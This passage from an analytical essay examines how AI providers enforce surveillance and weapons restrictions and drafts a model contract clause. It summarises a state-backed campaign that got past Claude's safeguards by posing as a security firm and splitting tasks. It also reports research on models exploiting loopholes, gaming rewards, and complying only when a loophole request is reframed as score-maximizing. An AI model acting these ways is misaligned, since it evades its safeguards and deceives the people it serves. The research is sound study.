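The labs' own records mostly cover ordinary accounts, which they can cut off without a negotiation. Anthropic's transparency page lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of the appeals. The page does not break the bans down by rule, so it does not show how many were for surveillance. Counts by category are possible. OpenAI published one for the first half of 2025, when it sent 75,027 reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material.

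OpenAI's threat reports describe selected cases in more detail. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing these reports, and October 2025. Several cases involved surveillance. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored protests in Western countries, apparently for Chinese security services. It cited its rule against "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals". The tool itself seemed to run on a version of Meta's Llama, so the ban disrupted the debugging and sales writing more than the surveillance.

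The October report described a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked for help with a proposal for a system that would warn police about the movements of Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. This is close to the functional definition's idea of inferring where people go from records collected for another purpose. The user stated the purpose openly, so OpenAI did not have to infer it from a series of small questions. A company that sees only a draft proposal cannot tell whether anyone built the system.

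In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. This is one of the few cases where a provider saw evidence of what a customer did after a refusal, though it didn't concern surveillance.

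In the clearest weapons case, a video that spread online in January 2025 showed a hobbyist engineer giving spoken orders to a motorized rifle mount he had connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI told him to stop and said it had identified the violation before reporters asked. Its rule against using its services to develop or use weapons plainly covered the rifle, and the engineer had published the evidence himself. In Case B, a drone maker describes its targeting software as decision support, so the rule does not plainly cover it, and the maker has not published evidence of a violation.

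Anthropic's most informative case was a cyber espionage campaign it detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic judged to be backed by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. This combined two of the five ways around a clause, renaming and splitting. Anthropic still noticed the pattern, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts. By then the attackers had broken into a few of their targets.

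In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through some 16 million exchanges. It had linked the accounts by their shared behavior. Case A's thousands of questions about the same few hundred phones would form a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Anthropic could see all of the companies' exchanges, but it could not see exchanges on the Pentagon's systems.

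The labs rarely disclose how many government customers they have refused or suspended, how many contracts contain exceptions, or what they do when a large customer breaks a rule. Klyman cites a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, in which three disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification for a decision. He warns that private contracts may leave regulators believing that the public policy applies when it does not.

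### Comparing the cases

| Case | Restriction invoked | Customer's description | Who found it | What the supplier could see | Response | Did the use move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | General terms, read as banning mass surveillance | Secure storage | Journalists | Bills, emails, storage volumes | Disabled some subscriptions | Yes, reportedly to Amazon |
| Paragon, Italy | No targeting of journalists or civil society | Monitoring suspected links to illegal immigration | WhatsApp | No logs without Italy's help | Ended the contracts | Unknown |
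| NSO, various governments | Only terrorism and serious crime | Crime or national security | Mostly researchers, journalists and WhatsApp | Disputed | Cut off ten customers | Saudi Arabia reportedly returned |
| Cellebrite, Serbia | Not disclosed | Police work | Amnesty International | Not disclosed | Stopped some customers | Unknown |
| Anthropic, US contractors | Ban on domestic surveillance | Law enforcement | The contractors asked first | The requests | Refused | Unknown |
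| OpenAI, protest monitoring | Ban on unauthorized monitoring | Code and sales material | OpenAI | Users' prompts | Banned the accounts | The tool already ran on another model |
| OpenAI, rifle mount | Ban on developing or using weapons | Hobby project | OpenAI, by its own account | Usage data and a public video | Told the engineer to stop | Unknown |

Outsiders discovered the misuse in most of the cases where a government was already using the product. The labs discovered misuse themselves only where they could read what users typed. The difference is probably due more to access than to diligence, since Microsoft had an elaborate human rights program and still learned of the archive from a newspaper. An AI company that installs its model on a classified network is in the same position as Microsoft or a worse one, because journalists will find it harder to get sources there.

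The record does not show that broad wording works better than specific wording. Broad terms helped Microsoft because nobody had thought to ban storing phone calls by name. OpenAI's fairly specific terms worked against the rifle because the act was unmistakable. Italy was able to argue over Paragon's specific term, and the White House over Anthropic's broad one.

In each of these cases, the supplier decided what its own restriction meant, without a court or arbitrator, and the customer either accepted the decision or went elsewhere. The outcome therefore depended less on the restriction's wording, and more on the supplier's right to suspend service, than it would in litigation. Microsoft's terms for generative AI let it limit access if it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that a customer broke the rules, so Microsoft could act on storage figures and emails without proving what was in the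 files.

Selection bias makes all of these patterns uncertain. Suppose suppliers find 60 serious breaches by customers and outsiders find 10 others. If suppliers deal with 57 of their 60 quietly, the public hears of 13 cases, 10 of them found by outsiders. Outsiders then appear to have made 77 percent of the discoveries, when the true figure is 14 percent. The real numbers are unknown, and suppliers with government customers have strong reasons to stay silent.

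The bias also affects who appears in the record. OpenAI's published surveillance cases mostly involve users linked to China, whom an American company can name without losing much business. This pattern does not show that American or European agencies break the rules less often. Some of those agencies may have negotiated exceptions that allow the same work.

Successful restrictions are harder to count than failures. An agency that drops a plan after reading a clause leaves no record, and neither does a drone maker that picks another supplier because the terms are too strict. Even a formal refusal usually stays private. Anthropic's refusals to the law enforcement contractors became public only because White House officials complained to a reporter.

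## A model clause and how it holds up

The suppliers that stopped a harmful use mostly relied on a right to suspend service, and they had to learn about the use first. A working restriction therefore needs more than a good definition. The clause below combines two definitions with exceptions, checks, remedies and a way to settle disputes. It is an original draft for a contract between an AI provider and a business or government customer, and no provider uses it.

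### A draft in ten parts

1. Purpose. This clause protects people from intrusive profiling and from reckless attacks.
2. Ban. The customer must not use the model, alone or through others, for surveillance or weapons use. Surveillance means contributing to finding or inferring where identifiable people go, whom they associate with, what they believe or how they live, if a project examines records about more than 100 people in 12 months. Weapons use means detecting, selecting or ranking people or property for attack, or ordering, guiding or carrying out an attack. The customer answers for results that it should have foreseen.
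3. Examples. The ban includes, without limitation, predictive policing, tracking people through purchased data, target ranking and fire control.
4. Exceptions. The ban exempts only: (a) a customer's analysis of its own records to provide or protect its service; (b) research that reports only on groups; (c) journalism intended for publication; (d) destroying munitions with nobody aboard, under a supervisor who can stop the system; (e) attacks that a person approves individually, with enough time and information to judge each target independently and freedom to refuse; (f) uses that the provider has cleared.
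5. Avoidance. The ban covers any arrangement that defeats its purpose, unless informed people could reasonably consider the arrangement consistent with that purpose.
6. Clearance. The provider must answer a written question about a planned use within ten working days. Silence counts as clearance.
7. Records. The customer must keep records of each project's purpose, data sources and results for three years and show them to an independent auditor on request.
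8. Interpreter. [Name] must decide any dispute about this clause within 14 days. The decision binds both sides until an arbitrator changes it.
9. Partners. The customer must impose this clause on everyone to whom it supplies the model or its results.
10. Remedies. If the provider reasonably believes that the customer has broken this clause, it may demand an explanation, then suspend the use, then end the contract.

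| Part | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It helps an interpreter choose between meanings that the words allow |
| Ban | It describes what the customer does, so a new name changes nothing |
| Examples | They give honest customers quick notice |
| Exceptions | A closed list stops customers from adding their own |
| Avoidance | It covers schemes nobody foresaw, with a limit modeled on Britain's double reasonableness test |
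| Clearance | A cautious customer can settle a doubt before spending money |
| Records | The provider cannot see what happens to answers outside its own systems |
| Interpreter | Neither side decides alone |
| Partners | A contract binds only the people who agreed to it |
| Remedies | The provider can stop one use without cutting off harmless work |

### Two hostile lawyers

The agency in case A and the drone maker in case B both hire good lawyers. The agency profiles several hundred named people from purchased phone records. The drone maker's software ranks targets for operators, who approve them within seconds.

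Both lawyers would attack the adjectives in the purpose. The agency's lawyer argues that analyzing records anyone can buy is not "intrusive", and the drone maker's lawyer argues that a good ranking makes attacks less "reckless". The sentence should describe the activity without judging it: *This clause keeps the model out of profiling people, whatever the source of the data, and out of attacks on targets that no person has properly judged.*

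The ban has gaps too. The agency could divide its names into lists of 90 and call each list a project, and the drone maker could say that its drones "neutralize" vehicles. Two rules from the earlier definitions close these gaps: *Lists belong to one project if their results end up together or serve one purpose. An attack is any use of force against people or property.* The examples don't need changing. The agency might argue that "predictive policing" means the ban is aimed at police forces and not intelligence agencies, but the examples also include purchased data.

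The exceptions hold up worst. The agency can claim that the phone records became "its own" when it bought them from the broker. Exception (a) should therefore cover only *analysis of records that the customer collected while serving the people in them, to provide or protect that service, if nobody else receives the results except where the law requires it*.

The drone maker relies on exception (e) and insists that three seconds is "enough time" for a trained soldier. The earlier test with planted targets could settle this if the clause set a pass mark: *The customer must show that its operators, working at normal speed, reject at least 18 of 20 wrong targets planted in a test.* Operators who notice only half of the wrong targets would pass about once in 5,000 attempts, while those who notice 95 percent would pass about 92 percent of the time. The army should run the test unannounced, since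 people who expect planted errors look harder for them.

The avoidance part contains a trap for the provider. The agency's lawyer could argue that the reasonableness limit protects every use that informed people disagree about, including uses the definitions plainly cover. A former official might also sign a letter pointing out that buying the data is legal. The repair reads: *This limit does not apply to uses that the definitions cover. Lawfulness alone does not make an arrangement consistent with the purpose.*

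Silence as clearance is a gift to the agency, which could send a vague question about "data analysis" just before a holiday and wait. *If the provider does not answer, the interpreter decides. Clearance covers only what the customer disclosed.*

When the auditor asks for records, the agency says they are classified, and the drone maker says the army has them. The clause's section on partners already requires the drone maker to impose the same record-keeping on the army. For the agency, the clause needs another rule: *The parties must name an auditor with any necessary security clearance before work starts. If the auditor cannot see the records, the provider may suspend the use.* The provider can then suspend the use without having to prove a breach with evidence that only the customer holds.

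The customer's obvious tactic against the interpreter is to delay. At 400 targets an hour for eight hours a day, the software in case B would rank 44,800 targets before a 14-day deadline. *The interpreter may assume withheld facts against the party that withheld them. The customer must pause a disputed weapons use until the interpreter decides or lifts the pause.* An army would strongly dislike the pause, because a mistaken complaint could switch off a feature during a battle. But the drones would still fly, soldiers could still pick targets themselves, and the interpreter could lift the pause within hours if it found the complaint weak.

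The drone maker could also copy the clause into its contract with the army and never enforce it, so *each partner's contract must let the provider enforce this clause directly*. Finally, the agency's lawyer would look elsewhere in the contract for a term that forbids the provider to suspend service, and would threaten to sue over a wrongful suspension. The remedies part should therefore end: *This clause prevails over conflicting terms. A good-faith suspension is not a breach.*

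The agency could still buy finished reports from a data company that uses the model. That would breach the ban on using the model "through others", but the provider could enforce the ban only if it found out.

### Three uses the clause should allow

A ship's crew uses a model to help identify incoming missiles, which an automatic gun then shoots down. Exception (d) covers this, but the words "with nobody aboard" are too strict, because a radar operator cannot look inside the target. A captain who made an honest mistake would break the contract. The exception should cover munitions that the supervisor *reasonably believes* have nobody aboard. With that wording, an accident like the one with the British Tornado might not be a breach, so the provider should also ask for the system's error rate beforehand.

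The draft could delay a hostage rescue. Suppose gunmen hold 40 people in a hotel, and the police ask a model to compare signals from 2,000 nearby phones to work out which belong to the gunmen. The project examines far more than 100 people, no exception covers it, and a clearance decision could take ten working days. The list needs another exception: *urgent action to save people from imminent death or serious injury, for up to 72 hours, if the customer reports it to the interpreter within a week*. The agency in case A might call its list of names an emergency, but the 72-hour limit would exclude its project, which runs for months. A police force that declared a new emergency every three days would have to explain the pattern to the interpreter.

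If the police also use a model to mark the gunmen on camera feeds for snipers, that is a weapons use. Exception (e) can allow it because a sniper who has watched a window for several minutes can judge the target without the model.

In the newspaper investigation, reporters search a leaked file of phone locations to show which officials met a lobbyist. The journalism exception allows the search, but the records part would let an auditor read the reporters' notes and perhaps identify the source. For journalism, *an editor's written statement replaces the audit*. The exception should also require that *the customer does not willingly share unpublished data*, so that a security firm with a newsletter cannot pass files to its clients. The word "willingly" protects a newspaper that has to obey a court order. Protecting real reporters this way means that a security firm with a convincing editor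 could still escape the audit.

With all the repairs, the clause grows from just over 300 words to about 560.

### Discretion, refusal and secrecy

A private company chose the clause's limits, such as the figure of 100 people and the operator test, even though an outsider interprets the clause. Public bodies could set such limits instead. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), the defense lawyer Anke Allenhöfer argues that governments should write legal requirements for military AI into their tenders, because engineers settle many important design questions before a weapon reaches soldiers. Allenhöfer would exclude products that fail verifiable criteria based on the laws of war, and give extra credit for qualities such as being easy to audit. Suppliers would also have to accept new legal reviews when their software changes.

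Under that approach, an army could put the operator test in its tender, and the drone maker would have to pass it to win the contract. This answers the objection about discretion better than any wording a provider could offer. But it doesn't help in case A, because the public body there wants the surveillance.

Powerful customers will refuse much of this. The Pentagon refused to accept two bans from Anthropic, so it is very unlikely to accept an outside interpreter who can pause a weapon. Before the talks, a provider should therefore decide which parts it can give up and prepare weaker wording for each, since deleting a part entirely can count against the provider in a later dispute. It should give up the definitions and the right to suspend last. Many customers have less power than the Pentagon, and a drone maker that needs the model may well sign.

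Classified work can be audited, though it is harder. The US Defense Contract Audit Agency already audits the costs of classified contracts. An auditor with a clearance could report only whether the customer complied and a few totals, such as the number of people examined. If 2 percent of a large set of attack approvals broke the rules, an auditor who checked 149 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

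In case A, the auditor should open the agency's stored files instead of sampling its questions. A single file with one person's name and months of movements would be enough to show a violation. The auditor could find a project the agency had left out of its records by comparing the number of requests the provider billed with the number in those records. The agency still decides who gets a clearance, so it could exclude an auditor it disliked. The provider's right to suspend the use is the only protection against that.

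### A shorter version and a public one

A provider with little bargaining power might still get this much:

*Without the provider's written consent, the customer must not use the model, alone or through others, to find or infer where more than 100 identifiable people go, whom they associate with, what they believe or how they live, or to select or rank targets for attack. The source of the data does not matter. If the provider reasonably believes that the customer has broken this clause, it may suspend that use, and a good-faith suspension is not a breach.*

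The clause doesn't appoint an interpreter, so the customer's lawyers are the first to decide what the ban covers, and a court may not correct them for years. It also omits an audit, so the provider must rely on its own logs and on journalists to learn of violations. Since there are no exceptions, a bank that wants to detect fraud has to ask for consent, and the provider will spend time on requests it always grants. The right to suspend does little on a network the provider cannot switch off, because there it could only withhold new versions and support.

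A public policy for ordinary users needs plainer language:

*Do not use our models to build a picture of people's movements, contacts, beliefs or private lives without their consent, or to help choose or attack targets. This applies whatever you call the work, wherever the data comes from and however you divide it up. You may search for someone in an emergency, do research that identifies nobody, protect your own customers from fraud, or report the news. If you are unsure, ask us first. If we restrict your account, we will tell you which rule we applied, and someone who did not make the decision will hear your appeal.*

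The public version protects even a single person, so it covers stalking, which the contract clause would miss. It is less precise, though, because it doesn't define "research" or "news", and a private investigator will claim to be doing both. The provider also judges its own rule, and the only check is an internal appeal. That is more acceptable here than in a government contract, because the provider can usually read what these users type, and most of them can switch to another company if they think a decision was unfair.

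### Testing a draft before signing

Only one reader did the hostile reading above. A provider can do better by paying two lawyers to look for loopholes separately, each acting for an imaginary customer with a definite aim, such as profiling 300 people without breaching the contract. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many loopholes remain. If one lawyer finds 12, the other finds 10 and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are left. The true number is probably higher, because a loophole that is hard for one lawyer to see is usually hard for the other.

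The provider can also test the reviewers by having a drafter plant a few subtle flaws in a contract and counting how many the reviewers report. For *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers planted serious flaws in real legislation, spending three to ten hours on each. In one example, a slightly narrower definition left safeguards elsewhere in the act without effect, although it still read like ordinary English.

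Another test uses a set of borderline cases, perhaps 40, including cases A and B and variants that change one fact at a time. Several people, at least one of whom should come from the customer's side, decide each case without conferring. The drafter can measure their disagreement with entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of readers giving each answer. If 12 readers all agree, the entropy is zero. If one dissents, it is 0.41, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is 1. The drafter then rewrites the parts of the clause that produced the highest scores, or leaves them to the interpreter. The parties can attach to the contract the cases on which they agree, much as US tax regulations include worked examples, and the interpreter can reason from them.

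*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated version of this kind of test. Five language models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the published principles for Anthropic's Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

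The researchers then had a model reword five of the most disputed rules and scored the results on 5,000 conversations, using one model that read each rule in 12 ways based on legal methods of interpretation. Average entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096 when a rule to "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights became a rule not to "infringe upon" them. It fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty became a rule to "not promote or condone" them.

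Most of the seven people who checked the chosen rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but a duty not to condone torture requires less than a duty to oppose it. Weakening a rule is an easy way to get readers to agree, so a drafter who uses this method should check that they still ban the cases the clause was written to stop.

### Language models that look for loopholes

Lawyers are expensive, while a model can read a draft thousands of times and may be better at exploiting the text than at reviewing it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, 2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but also to comply when a user asked for "some". Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. In a separate question, the same model always recognized that the user wanted more than one, so it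 had not misunderstood the request.

The researchers also used rules of the form "A and B or C", which mean different things depending on how the reader groups the words. Some stronger models switched between the groupings to suit their goal, though not consistently. The draft clause has a similar flaw. It defines weapons use to include "detecting, selecting or ranking people or property for attack", and a reader could attach "for attack" to "property" alone. Detecting people would then count as a weapons use, even for a drone that searches for earthquake survivors. The phrase should be "detecting, selecting or ranking targets for attack, whether people or property".

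These results suggest giving a model the customer's goal instead of asking it to list weaknesses. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations from which they removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. A model then proposed strategies, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that scored well under the rules. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61 percent of the ones the amendments had closed. Sampling many answers from the model without this training found 54 percent. In a simulation of airline tickets, a single travel plan matched nine of ten known loopholes, including booking a cheaper flight through a city and getting off there.

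Each time a strategy worked, the system added a rule against it. Later strategies often used the same trick, adjusted to the new wording, because many of the added rules addressed the visible result and not what made the trick possible. Multiplying the penalties by as much as 20 slowed the discovery of strategies but hardly reduced the number found. The repair to exception (a) is meant to avoid the weakness in those rules by basing the restriction on how the customer got the records. If it banned only "purchased records," the agency could rent them instead.

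Reviewers who use a model to find loopholes may need to describe the task as maximizing a score, because models in the study often refused a direct request for loopholes but rarely refused that version. A different model should judge the results, since the trained model identified only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative when it reviewed its own strategies. The rule systems were simulations, and another model scored the outcomes, so the percentages may not apply to contracts.

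Models also report loopholes that do not exist. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 real American tax schemes and changed one step in each so that it could not work. A tax lawyer would have rejected all of them, but when asked whether they were at least arguable, OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20 and the older Llama-3.3 accepted 31. When two earlier models had to invent schemes from the same facts and laws, an expert gave full marks to 11 of 36 from o1-preview and 7 of 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A model can therefore supply ideas that lawyers would miss, but someone has to spend hours checking them.

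The opposite error, missing a flaw, was more common with planted flaws. The best of six models that Sadler and Sherburn tested in 2025 found 10 percent of them. Models have improved a great deal since, so a drafter should rerun such a test with a current model before deciding whether to rely on it.

*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a more formal method that translates legal rules into code and simulates what people could do under them. The prototype exposed a tax loophole, but the models did not translate the rules well enough. A clause with terms like "enough time" would lose much of its meaning in code, though the 100-person limit and the deadlines would translate easily.

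### Language models that read rules

A provider might instead ask a model what its clause means to an ordinary reader. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom did something similar in a dispute over whether installing a backyard trampoline counted as "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that this assumes there is one correct answer and that a model can reliably supply it. A drafter wants to know every plausible reading, so it is better to ask the model for the strongest argument on each side than for a verdict.

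A single answer from a model is also unreliable, because it can change with the wording of the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 imaginary insurance disputes, each already judged by about 30 people. They asked every question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the customer was "not covered". In 2,061 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once. A party could therefore rephrase the question until it got the answer it wanted. With one phrasing, the best model, GPT-4, predicted the majority human view 83 percent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time.

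In one insurance dispute, a bathtub full of paint cracked, and the policy covered an "escape of water." GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people did. The researchers deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basics, and newer models may give more consistent answers. If two parties want to use a model's reading as evidence, they should still agree beforehand on the model and the phrasings, and count all the answers.

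Models may also favor broad readings. He and colleagues found that their five models tended to read rules broadly unless told otherwise, and that naming a method of interpretation usually reduced disagreement. A broad reading makes a clause look stronger than it would be in front of a judge who follows the text closely. The contract could also reduce uncertainty for human interpreters by stating that its definitions apply as written and that only the avoidance part depends on purpose.

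A long policy can have the opposite effect. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models judge 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Breaking any one rule should count as breaking the set, but models given all the rules together often excused conduct they had condemned under a single rule. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended that a parent try melatonin for a ten-year-old's sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice, yet found no violation when given the whole set.

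The two methods conflicted in 10 to 30 percent of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40 to 80 percent when it had all 57. Almost all the significant changes were toward leniency. Making the models go through the rules one by one helped three models and made two worse. Rewriting the rules helped more reliably, at least with the one model tested. Two automatically revised sets, which added an explicit priority order and exemptions, removed the conflict in 18 and 21 percent of conversations and created new conflicts in only 4 percent.

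If a provider enforces its policy with a model, a surveillance ban may therefore weaken as the policy around it grows. The provider can check each ban separately, though that takes more computing. The repaired clause has the same problem because it is 560 words long and has several exceptions. It should state which parts prevail, for instance that the examples never narrow the definitions and that an exception applies only if the customer can show that it does.

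AI agents increasingly do customers' work, so they may also have to follow the clause. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested how agents responded to small changes in a regulation's wording, with 25 trials for each combination. In one enforcement setting, xAI's Grok always complied when the regulator "expects" something, complied 8 percent of the time when it "recommends" it, and never complied when it "encourages" it. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS always complied with all seven verbs tested. A clause that agents may have to follow should say "must not", rather than "should not" as Google's Pentagon contract reportedly does.

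Some models also complied less when the text called a payment a "charge" instead of a "fine", apparently because they treated it as a price. For Google's Gemini, the gap was 36 percentage points at a medium amount. When a provider adds a fixed payment to its remedies, lawyers avoid calling it a fine or a penalty in the contract, because American courts refuse to enforce penalties. The customer's instructions to its agents could still call it a fine.
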